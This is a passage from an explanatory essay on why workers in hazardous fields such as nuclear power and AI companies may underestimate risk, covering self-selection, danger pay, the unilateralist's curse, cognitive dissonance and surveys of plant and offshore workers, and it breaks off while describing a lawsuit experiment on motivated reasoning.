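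Workers can receive danger pay and still underestimate the danger. The marginal worker in the example thinks the chance of injury is 1%. If it is really 2%, an economist who divides his $4,000 in danger pay by the true risk will conclude that he wants $2,000 for each percentage point, when he actually wants $4,000. Optimism among the people who took the job therefore makes them seem to value safety less than they do. Governments use such calculations to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, the total that a large group would pay to prevent one expected death among its members. Chikitani estimated it at $1.10 million for Brazil using workers who presumably knew their risks, compared with $0.73 million when the calculation did not account for uncertainty. Singleton (2021), in *Behavioral Bias in Occupational Fatality Risk*, concludes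 that existing estimates should be multiplied by at least 1.35.

The economists Peter Dorman and Leslie Boden reject most of this in *Risk without reward*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. They argue that the theory assumes full employment, with workers who know the risks and could find an equally good job elsewhere. Real workers often face unemployment, and employers have an incentive to hide dangers. The 1.5 million nursing assistants in the United States have more than twice the average injury rate, yet their median pay barely exceeds the poverty level for a family of four. Dorman and Boden also object to the statistics, because researchers typically assign each worker the average death rate of a whole industry or occupation, leave out fatal diseases, and fail to separate the effect of danger on wages from the effects of an industry's other features.

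The statistician Andrew Gelman sided with Dorman in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), but several of his readers replied that newer and better-designed studies do find extra pay for risk. One sceptic in that discussion was willing to believe that fishing crews in Alaska get it, since everyone there knows the danger and capable hands are probably hard to find. A sensible middle position seems to be that workers can demand danger pay when they can see the danger and can go elsewhere.

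If Dorman and Boden are right about poorly paid workers, self-selection should also be weak among them. A nursing assistant with no other offer takes the job whatever she thinks of the risk, so her estimate needn't differ from anyone else's when she starts. A sought-after engineer can choose between employers. If a maker of medical software would pay her almost as much as a reactor company or an AI company, even a moderate worry could lead her to turn down the riskier job. Both kinds of sorting can therefore be stronger among workers like her.

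The theory of compensating wages fits her less well, though, because it concerns danger to the worker, and an AI catastrophe would reach her in either job. She might instead want compensation for taking part in something that could harm others, as people do in the research on immoral work described earlier. We can't treat a high salary as evidence of such compensation, because people with scarce skills earn high pay anyway, and very productive workers can often get both good pay and safety. If a company offers far more than its rivals, it may attract some worried people who would otherwise have refused, as the $12,000 offer did in the example. Its recruits would then be less unusual in their beliefs, although they would have a lot of money at stake from the first day.

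### Do organizations collect people who agree about risk?

Schneider's theory of attraction, selection and attrition holds that organizations influence who joins them, in addition to people's own comparisons between jobs. The cycle begins with founders, who set up an organization to pursue goals they care about and so attract people who like those goals. Schneider warned that an organization whose members have grown very similar may be slow to notice that it needs to change.

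Suppose the founders of a reactor company believe their design can't melt down. Someone who doubts this is less likely to find the company's goals attractive, and if she applies and voices her doubts at the interview, she may seem a poor fit. The company could then fill up with people who share the founders' belief, even if it never asks applicants about risk.

But Schneider and his colleagues' evidence from 142 American organizations is about managers' personalities. Orderly, analytical people might cluster in one company and still disagree about the danger of a meltdown. To show that beliefs about risk cluster too, researchers would have to question recruits at several organizations before their first day, and find that recruits to the same organization agreed more than recruits to different ones. They would also have to measure tolerance for risk separately. There appears to be no such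 study of nuclear companies, biological laboratories or AI companies.

The closest direct evidence on nuclear technology is Sjöberg's finding that Swedish pupils on science and technology courses were already less worried about it than other pupils. But probably few of those pupils went on to work in nuclear power, and worry is a less precise measure than a risk estimate. The selection effect that Goossens and Méon found among economics students shows that people can choose a field according to their beliefs, but the belief in that study was about the benefits of trade, not physical danger. The evidence on who enters biology and AI is mostly anecdotal.

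### Joining because of the danger

Fear of a technology can also lead people to work on it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, helped persuade the American government to begin the research that led to the Manhattan Project, and he then worked on the project himself. Some people join AI companies for similar reasons. They think somebody will build very powerful systems anyway, and they would rather have careful people do it or want to help make the systems safe. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company that presents safety as its purpose.

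A small change to Chikitani's formula shows how this reverses the sorting. Suppose an engineer thinks that by joining she could prevent some of the harm. The greater the danger, the more there is to prevent, so we can write the value she places on this as a·r̃, where r̃ is now her estimate of the danger to everyone and γ is how much she dislikes taking part in creating it. She joins if

w − γr̃ + a·r̃ ≥ v

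A higher estimate of the danger still keeps her away if a is smaller than γ, but makes her more likely to join if a is larger. Someone who sees almost no danger in AI has little reason to leave a good job elsewhere for a safety team, even if he could achieve a lot there.

People may also join because they believe the technology is powerful, whether or not it alarms them. An engineer who expects AI to remain a clever text generator has less reason to devote her career to it, and less reason to fear that it will kill everyone, than one who expects it to transform medicine and warfare. If engineers like her stay out, people in the field will on average expect both greater benefits and a greater risk of catastrophe than people outside it. Bao and colleagues found that AI scientists were about twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits, which is consistent with this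 explanation, though the scientists could also have come to that view through their work.

People who join because they are alarmed are also selected for optimism, since joining to make a technology safer makes sense only to someone who thinks that it can be made safer and that an insider can help. Someone just as frightened who thinks the problem is hopeless, or that the company would ignore her, has a reason to stay outside and campaign against the technology. A safety team made up of people who joined for this reason could therefore think the danger is high if nothing is done and still be too confident that it can prevent it. Survey answers giving only the chance of catastrophe would combine these two beliefs in one number.

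## How far can selection alone move the average opinion?

The earlier example of a thousand engineers showed that selection can make a workforce too optimistic even if every member has judged the danger honestly. The evidence that people sort themselves by belief is limited, but we can calculate how much it would matter if they did. Selection hardly moves the average estimate when people nearly agree, but it can halve it when they disagree as widely as AI researchers do about extinction.

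### The average among those who join

Suppose that people's risk estimates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Everyone with an estimate below a cut-off c joins, and everyone else stays out. The average among those who join is

μ − σ·φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (c − μ)/σ

Here a is the distance from the mean to the cut-off in standard deviations. Φ(a) is the share of people below the cut-off, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, e^(−a²/2)/√(2π).

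To derive this, let z be a person's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The average z among those who join is the integral of z·φ(z) over all z below a, divided by their share Φ(a). Since the slope of φ at z is −z·φ(z), the integral equals −φ(a). Those who join therefore average φ(a)/Φ(a) standard deviations below the mean, and multiplying by σ converts this to the original units. *The Truncated Normal Distribution* (Burkardt, 2014) gives a formula for the mean of a bell curve cut at both ends, which reduces to this one when there is no lower limit.

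A bell curve over probabilities would include some below zero, so it is better to use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and 10% has −2.20. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 10% to 18%.

Suppose estimates of the risk centre on 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and only people whose estimates are below 10% join. The cutoff is then a = (−2.20 + 2.94)/1.5 ≈ 0.50 standard deviations above the centre, with Φ(a) ≈ 0.69 and φ(a) ≈ 0.35. About 69% of people qualify, and their mean log-odds is −2.94 − 1.5 × 0.35/0.69 ≈ −3.71, or a probability of about 2.4%. If the true chance is 5%, errors in log-odds cancel out across the whole population, yet the insiders' average is less than half the true figure. The 31% who refuse average about 23%, so they are too pessimistic as a group, also without any bias.

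The size of the gap depends on which average a survey reports. The median falls from 5% to 2.8%. The ordinary mean of the probabilities falls further, from 10% to 3.5%, because much of the original 10% came from a minority with very high estimates, none of whom joined.

This table shows the insiders' average (converted back from log-odds) for other cut-offs and amounts of disagreement. The population's estimates centre on 5% throughout.

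| Range of the middle two thirds of opinions | Only those below 5% join | Only those below 10% join | Only those below 20% join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 8% (σ = 0.5) | 3.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 2% to 13% (σ = 1) | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| 1% to 19% (σ = 1.5) | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.7% to 28% (σ = 2) | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Selection has a stronger effect when people disagree widely about a danger, because more of them hold estimates above the cut-off and stay out, and those who join include more people with extremely low estimates. Selection should therefore matter little for a danger that accident statistics have measured well, and much more for a catastrophe that has never happened.

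A standard deviation of 1.5 is realistic for AI. A bell curve that matches the AI Impacts survey, with its median of 10% and 26% of respondents at 25% or more, has a standard deviation of about 1.7. It also implies an ordinary mean of 18%, which is what the survey found. (These people had already entered the field, so the spread among everyone who might have entered could be different.)

### Weaker sorting, and people who join because they are alarmed

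The sharp cut-off is the least realistic part of the example, because people also choose a job for its pay, its location and how interesting the work is, and employers look for skill. Suppose we rank everyone by their overall tendency to end up in the job, and that this tendency also follows a bell curve. If it has a correlation of ρ with believing the danger is small, the shift in the average opinion shrinks to ρσφ(a)/Φ(a), where Φ(a) is still the share who join.

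Suppose the top tenth join, so that φ(a)/Φ(a) is about 1.75, and σ is 1.5 as before. With a perfect correlation (ρ = 1), the insiders' average would be 0.4%. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 2.3%, and with no correlation it would stay at 5%. An AI company employs a tiny fraction of the people who could work in the field, but they aren't necessarily the most optimistic ones. That depends on ρ, which nobody seems to have measured.

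Even a few people who join because they are alarmed can raise the insiders' average a lot, because their estimates are so much higher than the rest. In the example with the 10% cut-off, the insiders' average was 2.4%. People who put the danger above 20% make up 15% of the population and average about 35%. If they are half as likely to join as the people below 10%, the insiders' average rises to 3.2%. If they are equally likely to join, it rises to 4.1%. At one and a half times as likely, it returns to 5%, and at twice as likely it reaches 5.9%, which makes the insiders more pessimistic than the population.

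An average of 5% could therefore hide strong selection. In this example, nobody in the workforce falls between 10% and 20%. The workforce might divide into a calm majority that builds the systems and a frightened minority that tests them, and who makes the decisions would then matter more than the average.

### Choosing the project that looks best

People who join a project have often chosen it over others, and this can make them look too optimistic even if nobody stayed away out of fear. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, analyses people who reason correctly but have differing priors, or different beliefs before seeing any evidence. Someone who picks the action he considers most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them, because if he had underestimated them, he would probably have picked something else.

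A simple example shows how far selection can move opinion. An engineer rates N reactor designs from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to work safely, and chooses the one she rates highest. Her ratings are independent and spread evenly over that range. The highest rating is below x only if all N ratings are, which has probability x^N, so its average is N/(N + 1). She rates her chosen design 0.8 on average if she considered four, and 0.9 if she considered nine. An outsider whose ratings are also spread evenly, but independent of hers, rates it 0.5 on average, however many she considered.

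In practice, the two would have read some of the same test reports. Suppose the outsider has a three-quarters chance of giving each design the same rating as the engineer, and otherwise rates it independently. He then gives her favourite of nine designs 0.8 on average, and the average gap between their ratings of it shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1.

The gap between the engineer's opinion and the outsider's doesn't show which of them is right. If the outsider picked a favourite of his own, the engineer would think he overrated it. Two rival companies could each believe that their own reactor is safe and the other's is mediocre, even if nobody at either company reasoned badly.

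The same mechanism affects how people explain failures. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) shows that people with differing priors tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, and that this hinders learning. If a valve leaks, the engineer who chose the design because she thought it sound will readily suspect a bad batch of steel. An outsider who never thought so highly of the design will be quicker to blame it.

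Employers can add to the effect when they hire. A manager who believes in a design would rather delegate to someone who also believes in it, because that person will make the decisions the manager considers right. Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* gives this as one of two reasons why people in a firm share beliefs. The other is that colleagues learn from the same experience, so their beliefs converge over time. Hiring people who agree is useful to the firm because it needs less supervision to get the work done its way, whereas in Schneider's theory people are drawn to others like themselves. But Van den Steen also shows that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in agreement, because a manager who thinks doubters are wrong sees little value in hiring them.

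### When the most optimistic person decides

If any one of several companies or governments can start a dangerous project, the average opinion among them may hardly matter. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone. The project has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the probability that at least one actor starts a harmful project is

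P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose N actors independently estimate a project's value, V, and each starts the project if their estimate is above zero. The project goes unstarted only if all N errors are below −V, which has probability F(−V)^N, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If the value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor starts the project by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor starts it is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the true value, but the highest estimate tends to be further above it the more actors there are.

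Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought them in, but it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought in 1859 that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The model assumes the project is worth the same whoever carries it out. An AI company that thinks it will be more careful than its rivals rejects this assumption, and may go ahead while agreeing that the world would be better off if nobody did. The model also leaves out profit, which could lead a company to start a project it expects to do harm overall.

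A majority vote among those who could act would remove most of the problem in the model, because the outcome would no longer depend on the most extreme estimate. But self-selection could undermine the vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't carry out a project only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among companies that can build the most powerful AI would leave out everyone who decided years ago not to try.

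People disagree about whether society should discourage acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from mavericks their contemporaries opposed, so it is not clear that more deference would have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, goes too far in treating this as a concession that the historical record is against them, because Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. Even if history went well, that could be because strong pressure to conform offset the curse. This dispute over how often lone actors have done good doesn't affect the arithmetic.

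### What should an insider do who knows about the selection?

Selection makes insiders too optimistic only if people disagree about the risk and do not fully adjust their estimates for that disagreement. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% has a reason to raise her estimate if she learns that the estimates of equally competent people centre on 5%. Suppose that everyone in the earlier example moves halfway towards 5% in log-odds before deciding whether to join. Opinions are then closer together, so 84% of people join instead of 69%, and the insiders' average estimate is 4.1% instead of 2.4%. If everyone moved all the way to 5%, everyone would join and selection would have no effect.

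How far the engineer should move her estimate depends on why people disagree. If they had the same priors, they could differ only because they had seen different evidence. She could then treat a classmate's refusal to join as a sign of evidence she hasn't seen, and should respond almost as if she had seen it herself. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people with the same priors can't disagree if their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

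Rational actors with common priors can avoid much of the unilateralist's curse even if they can't talk to each other. Each should estimate the project's value on the assumption that all the others have decided against it, because one actor's decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the effect for projects whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, when the errors in the actors' estimates have the same spread. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0. If there are two possible actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if its estimate is above 1.

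None of this will persuade someone who thinks the others began with mistaken priors. The engineer in the reactor example can know that an outsider would rate her favourite design 0.5, and know the formula N/(N + 1), and still stand by her 0.9, because she thinks the outsider's rating reflects a mistaken prior and contains no evidence that she lacks. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the assumption of identical priors is problematic and that people only roughly approximate ideal reasoners. Disagreements about unprecedented catastrophes may depend especially heavily on priors, because there is so little direct evidence to bring people's estimates closer together.

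Insiders who are willing to learn from others may still be misled if they consult only other insiders. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, models investors who judge a new project by how earlier projects that looked equally good to them turned out. They can see results only for projects that somebody carried out, usually because of other favourable information. The rejected projects would have done worse on average, so investors who ignore them become too optimistic and invest too much. Similarly, an engineer who compares her estimate of 2% with her colleagues' average of 2.4% will find the two reassuringly close. She would have to ask people who turned the job down to discover that she is on the optimistic side.

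## Do workers talk themselves into believing that their work is safe?

Selection can make a workforce too optimistic even if nobody changes their mind. But workers may also lower their estimate of the danger after they take the job, because it is unpleasant to be afraid at work. A well-known economic model shows how this could lead them to refuse protection they would otherwise have wanted. Surveys find that people in some hazardous plants are fairly calm, but other studies show that workers notice how dangerous their jobs are and respond to new warnings. None of this research followed people from before they took the job, so it can't show how much of the calm comes from wishful thinking.

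### From Festinger to dangerous jobs

The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Two thoughts are dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other, as with "I smoke" and "smoking will kill me". Dissonance is uncomfortable, and more so when the thoughts are important to the person. A smoker can relieve the discomfort by quitting, by deciding that the evidence about cancer is weak, or by finding a thought that makes smoking seem reasonable, such as that it keeps his weight down. Quitting is hard, so smokers often change their beliefs instead.

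People often feel dissonance after making a choice, because the option they took has drawbacks and the ones they gave up had attractions. A miner who turned down a warehouse job can feel better about his decision if he concludes that the mine is fairly safe. Dissonance theory implies that a miner has less need to believe this if something else justifies his choice, such as very high pay or the lack of any other job.

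The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built a model on Festinger's theory in 1982. They assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that beliefs last once adopted. In the model, a worker takes a hazardous job because it pays more than a safe one. At first there is no protective equipment. She is afraid and dislikes the feeling, so she adopts a lower estimate of the danger. When good equipment later becomes available, she still holds the low estimate and doesn't think the equipment is worth its price.

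When she first chooses her belief, she weighs the relief from fear against the accidents the belief will later cause. She isn't stupid or ill-informed. In an appreciation of Dickens on Econlib, a former student describes the people in the model as fully rational agents who deliberately choose to be irrational.

### The price of fear

A simplified version of the model shows this trade-off. Let q be the true chance of an accident in the second year, L her loss from an accident, and s the price of equipment that prevents it. She chooses to believe that the chance is q\*, and her fear lowers her well-being in the first year by k·q\*. In the second year she buys the equipment only if her expected loss is at least its price, or q\*L ≥ s.

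The lowest belief at which she will still buy is therefore s/L. A higher one would frighten her more without protecting her any better. If she isn't going to buy, she may as well believe that the danger is zero. She denies the danger if

qL < s + k·s/L

The left side is the expected cost of going without protection, and the right side is the price of the equipment plus the fear she must live with to make sure she buys it.

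Suppose the true chance of an accident is 5%, an accident costs $100,000, the equipment costs $2,000, and each percentage point of believed risk causes $2,000 worth of fear. The danger in the first year is the same whatever she believes, so the table leaves it out.

| What she believes | Fear | Equipment | Expected accident loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (accurate) | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
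| 2% (just enough to buy) | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 0%, and a rule requires the equipment | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

If she believed the true risk, she would spend $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. But the total cost is lowest if she denies the danger, so she goes unprotected. If each percentage point of believed risk caused only $1,000 worth of fear, a belief of 2% would bring the total to $4,000, and she would choose that belief instead. She would also choose it if the true danger were 8%, since denial would then cost $8,000. In that case she would buy the equipment but still underestimate the danger by three quarters.

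In standard economic theory, a worker who knows the danger buys any safety equipment that is worth its price, so a rule can only force it on people who have good reason not to want it. In this model, by contrast, a rule protects the worker even if she isn't afraid, and it cuts her total cost from $5,000 to $2,000. She would have favoured the rule before she took the job, but she might oppose it in the second year, when she believes the danger is zero and the equipment looks like a waste of $2,000. She may not keep the whole gain, because an employer could attract workers with less extra pay once the job was safer.

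The rule helps only if the equipment is worth having. If the equipment cost $6,000, the rule would leave her worse off than denial does. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gives an extreme real case in an Econlib article. In 1987, the American workplace safety agency adopted a formaldehyde standard that cost $78 billion for each life it was expected to save. Regulators may also have convenient beliefs. *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an essay from the free-market publisher FEE, applies dissonance theory to the "iron triangle" of legislators, government agencies and interest groups.

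The model's first step is also open to dispute, since Dorman and Boden deny in a report for the Economic Policy Institute that dangerous jobs generally pay more. Even if they are right, a nursing assistant who took the job because she had no other offer may dislike being afraid just as much as someone drawn by higher pay, and she can lower her estimate of the danger for the same reason. She has less to justify in Festinger's sense, though, because she had little choice.

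A worker who doesn't wear her respirator may still think her work is as dangerous as she did before. Yang (2025), a theoretical paper on how past actions shape later views, describes people in risky industries as gradually becoming desensitized and caring less about safety rules. A desensitized worker might still put the chance of an accident at 5% but be more willing to accept it.

### Calm in nuclear plants and on oil platforms

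Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993), in *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, surveyed 428 employees of a nuclear power plant, using some questions from earlier surveys of the public and of industrial workers so that the answers could be compared. The employees did not see hazards at work as a big problem. They rated the safety of nuclear plants more highly than the public did and thought a serious accident less likely. Dissonance would explain these answers, but so would selection or daily experience of the plant's safety systems.

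*Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen, 1995), a second analysis of 428 staff, found that workers who trusted top management more and were more satisfied with it considered nuclear power safer. Workers may trust the people in charge because they want to feel safe. But good management also makes a plant safer, so a worker who has seen her managers spend money on repairs has good reason to worry less.

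Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg studied 236 people from ten occupational groups at two Swedish nuclear plants. They judged the radiation risk in their jobs to be about average compared with other risks, so they did not deny the risk outright. Those who knew less about radiation felt more at risk. This fits the idea that knowledge reassures people, but people who are calm about radiation may also find it easier to read about. Most participants were satisfied with the safety measures, but some of the temporary workers hired through outside contractors were not. Dissonance theory could explain this, since temporary workers have committed less to the plant and so have less to justify. They may also have had worse conditions.

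Workers on oil platforms live with the hazard for weeks at a time. The Norwegian researcher Torbjørn Rundmo surveyed 915 of them on eight platforms in 1990, with a response rate of 92%. Their satisfaction with safety measures was related to injury rates, so it seems to have partly reflected real conditions. In a follow-up in 1994 with 1,138 respondents, significantly fewer felt at risk, and workers were more satisfied with safety but reported more stress. Safety improvements could explain why they felt safer. But average perceived risk would also have fallen if the most frightened workers of 1990 had left offshore work by 1994, and comparing the totals from the two surveys can't rule that out.

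Offshore workers admit to some fears. Rundmo and Sjöberg (1998), in *Risk Perception by Offshore Oil Personnel During Bad Weather Conditions*, questioned 179 people across three shifts on one platform. Only a minority worried about the platform's movements, but more worried about its construction. If workers simply suppressed their fears, we might expect them to stop worrying about the construction first, because they could do nothing about it.

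The setting of a survey may affect the answers, because a worker who suspects that his employer will see the results has a reason to sound calm even if he isn't. The nuclear staff filled in their questionnaires at work. *Risk perception and safety in the UK offshore oil and gas industry* describes a survey of 622 workers on six British platforms, designed to match Rundmo's. The government's safety regulator and six oil companies paid for the British survey.

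### How workers at La Hague talk

The anthropologist Françoise Zonabend studied how workers talk to each other about danger around La Hague, a plant in Normandy that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. Zonabend (1993) reports that the official terms for handling radioactive material came from the household, such as "cleaning", "cooking" and "preparing a soup". The men disliked these terms and found ways to make themselves sound braver. They called cautious colleagues *rentiers*, after people who live off their investments, and bold ones "kamikazes".

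Zonabend (2010), in *The nuclear everyday*, quotes a technician from the steel region of Lorraine who joined after seeing a newspaper advertisement in 1977. He knew little about nuclear energy, but he saw it as the future, and getting in felt like joining NASA. Most of the plant's technicians seem to have arrived in a similar frame of mind. Later recruits knew more about the risks, yet all of them gave the same reassurance that working there was less risky than driving a car each morning.

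The recruits may have been right about ordinary accidents. Viscusi (1993), in *The Value of Risks to Life and Health*, puts the annual chance of death in the United States at 1 in 5,000 from motor accidents and 1 in 10,000 from accidents at work. But those are averages for another country, and they don't cover a cancer that appears twenty years later or a disaster at the plant. The recruits may therefore have chosen a comparison that left out what people fear most about a nuclear plant.

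Zonabend concludes that workers and local people recognized that a catastrophe was possible but denied that it could happen to them. This resembles Sjöberg's finding that people rate risks to themselves lower than risks to others, a tendency that is also common among people far from any nuclear plant. Zonabend's conclusion also suggests that a worker can hold two estimates of the risk at once, and a survey may record either one depending on how the question is worded.

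Other interpretations are possible. People near La Hague also rarely discussed the danger in public, which she took as a sign of denial. But Reflets de la physique, a French physics magazine, notes that silence about nuclear power is common to all such sites and that different authors interpret it differently. People may keep quiet because they have already made up their minds, or because a neighbour works at the plant. Still, unlike the surveys, the ethnography shows how a new worker could pick up a reassuring belief, such as the comparison with driving, from the people around him.

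### Workers who know the danger

The study of 496 American workers mentioned earlier found that workers' views of the danger in their jobs were closely related to their industries' injury rates. If workers routinely denied danger, the two should bear little relation. Viscusi reports in Econlib that 24% of workers called their jobs dangerous in industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, such as the manufacture of women's outerwear. In industries with forty or more, such as logging, 100% did.

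This rules out the cruder form of the theory, in which a logger tells himself that logging is safe, but not a milder form, in which he underestimates the danger. A logger who puts his chance of serious injury at 2% when it is 6% would still call his job dangerous. And people tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones even when they have no motive to do so, as Viscusi notes. If people judged a 1% risk to be 2% and a 10% risk to be 6%, workers in the most dangerous jobs would be too optimistic and those in the safest jobs too pessimistic, even without dissonance.

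Workers also seem to notice dangers that are hard to see, such as the risk of cancer from chemicals. This cancer takes years to appear, so the risk should be one of the easier ones to deny. In *Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer*, Robinson built an index of cancer risk from toxicological data and exposure records. Workers' reports of their own exposure tracked the index, and the more exposed workers were more likely to quit.

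The best experiment is in Viscusi and O'Connor's *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984). In 1982 they surveyed workers at four chemical companies and asked them to mark the yearly risk of injury in their jobs on a scale that also showed the average for private industry. They then showed each worker a randomly chosen hazard label for one of four substances: asbestos, TNT, an irritant that makes the eyes water, or sodium bicarbonate (baking soda). They told him that this substance would replace the chemicals he now handled and asked him to mark the risk again.

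Viscusi and Evans (1990), in *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, later analysed the 249 workers whose estimates rose. Their average estimate roughly tripled, from 8.4% to 24.9%, and they wanted about 17% more pay to accept the change. This group's average had to rise, because the group excludes everyone whose estimate stayed the same or fell. But almost all the workers whose estimates fell had seen the baking soda label, so workers were clearly responding to what they read. The labels for dangerous chemicals also made workers more likely to want to leave. Farid and Lirtzman's *Effects of Hazard Warning on Workers' Attitudes and Risk-Taking Behavior* (1991), a similar experiment in Egyptian chemical companies, found the same pattern in workers' estimates, pay demands and intentions to quit.

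These experiments are weaker evidence against Akerlof and Dickens than they look. In the model, a worker distorts her belief about a danger she has already accepted. The chemical workers judged a substance they had never agreed to handle, and they had something to gain from taking the warning seriously. A closer test of the model would give half of them the label before they accepted the new work and the other half some months later. If dissonance matters, the second group should take the warning less seriously.

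The workers' first answers are stronger evidence against the model, because they concerned jobs that the 249 workers had held for almost eight years on average. Their estimates were 46% above the chemical industry's official accident rate. Official figures omit diseases that develop slowly, so the workers may not have overestimated the danger, but their answers show little sign of denial. They also had less reason to hide their worries than the nuclear staff did. The survey was for a doctoral dissertation in another state, and they were told that their employers wouldn't see the answers.

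### Learning on the job

Viscusi's own explanation is that people take jobs whose dangers they only vaguely understand, learn from experience and quit if the job is too dangerous for the pay. In an Econlib article, he says that more than a third of workers who quit manufacturing jobs do so after discovering greater hazards than they expected. In his 1993 review, he makes a more cautious claim, based on a statistical analysis, that the quit rate in manufacturing would fall by about a third if employers removed all job risks and kept wages the same. That shows that danger leads people to quit, but not that it was greater than they expected.

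People who stay in a dangerous job should judge its risk more accurately over time if they learn from experience, but should keep underestimating it if they are reducing dissonance. Chikitani inferred that experienced Brazilian workers already knew the risk, because a colleague's death did not make them more likely to quit. But a worker who decided long ago that the job was safe, and who explains away each accident, would also stay. Research that Viscusi cites found that experienced workers in hazardous jobs get more extra pay for the danger. This favours learning, because people who had persuaded themselves that there was no danger would have little reason to hold out for extra pay. But experience doesn't seem to correct everyone's beliefs, since Singleton found more recently that the least educated workers judge their risk of death poorly.

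### Following people from before they join

A survey of current staff records what people believe after they have chosen the job, got used to it and decided to stay, so it can't separate the effects of each. Asking about years of service doesn't solve this. If workers with ten years' service are calmer than newcomers, they may have learned from experience, they may have talked themselves into believing the work is safe, or their more anxious colleagues may have left.

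Researchers would do better to question the same people when they apply, after they sign the contract but before their first shift, and a year later. In an invented example, the public puts a plant's yearly risk of injury at 8%, and staff who have worked there for a year put it at 5%.

| Explanation | When applying | After signing, before the first shift | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 5% | 5% | 5% |
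| Dissonance | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Learning | 8% | 8% | 5% |

The middle measurement matters most, because a recruit who has signed has a decision to justify but hardly any new experience of the plant. Even so, a fall in her estimate of the danger wouldn't prove dissonance, since she might have learned something reassuring at the interview. Researchers could test for dissonance by comparing recruits at two plants, one of which has far more injuries than applicants expect. Learning from experience should raise recruits' estimates at that plant, while dissonance should lower them at both.

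The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who quit or turned the job down. They would need to ask separately how much extra pay each person wanted for a stated risk, to distinguish recruits who had stopped minding the danger from those who had stopped believing in it.

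## Does having a stake in a project change what people believe about it?

A stake in a project can change what people believe about it. When experimenters randomly assigned people a side to argue or a product to recommend, their private judgments moved towards the conclusion that suited them. The shift was large in some laboratory studies and modest outside the laboratory. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on the staff of a nuclear plant or an AI company, so we can only guess how much of their calm about the risks comes from pay, shares and pride.

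### Finding reasons for a welcome conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. An engineer whose bonus depends on a reactor therefore can't simply decide that it is safe. People search their memory for helpful facts and don't notice that the search is one-sided. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, may recall her good marks more readily than her bad ones. She feels objective because the marks are real, even though she could have argued the opposite from other things she knows.

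Wishes should therefore matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious accident, or odds of 1 to 9. She sees two worrying test results, each of which would triple the odds at face value, and two reassuring ones, each of which would cut them to a third. The results cancel out, so her estimate should stay at 10%. But if she decides that the worrying tests were unrealistic and that each should raise the odds by only half, her estimate falls to about 3%. A colleague who also starts at 10% but discounts the reassuring tests to the same degree ends up at about 31%.

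People have less room to disagree about a technology's dangers when it has a long accident record. For a catastrophe that has never happened, most of the evidence consists of tests on smaller systems, analogies and theoretical arguments, and people can find respectable reasons to doubt any of these. This makes it easy for insiders to believe what they want, and just as easy for outsiders who have built careers on warning about the technology.

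Kunda also recounts an objection critics raised in the 1970s, that people may reach convenient conclusions because they fit what they already believed, not because they want them to be true. An engineer who has watched ten reactors run safely has a reason to doubt one bad test result whether or not she owns shares. Researchers can address this objection by assigning the stake at random, so that people on each side start with similar beliefs on average.

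### Lawsuits, commissions and debates

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of participants acted out a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both members of a pair read the same file. Some learned before reading it whether they would represent the plaintiff or the defendant, and others learned afterwards. The experimenters paid for accurate predictions of the judge's award, so participants had a reason to say what they expected.

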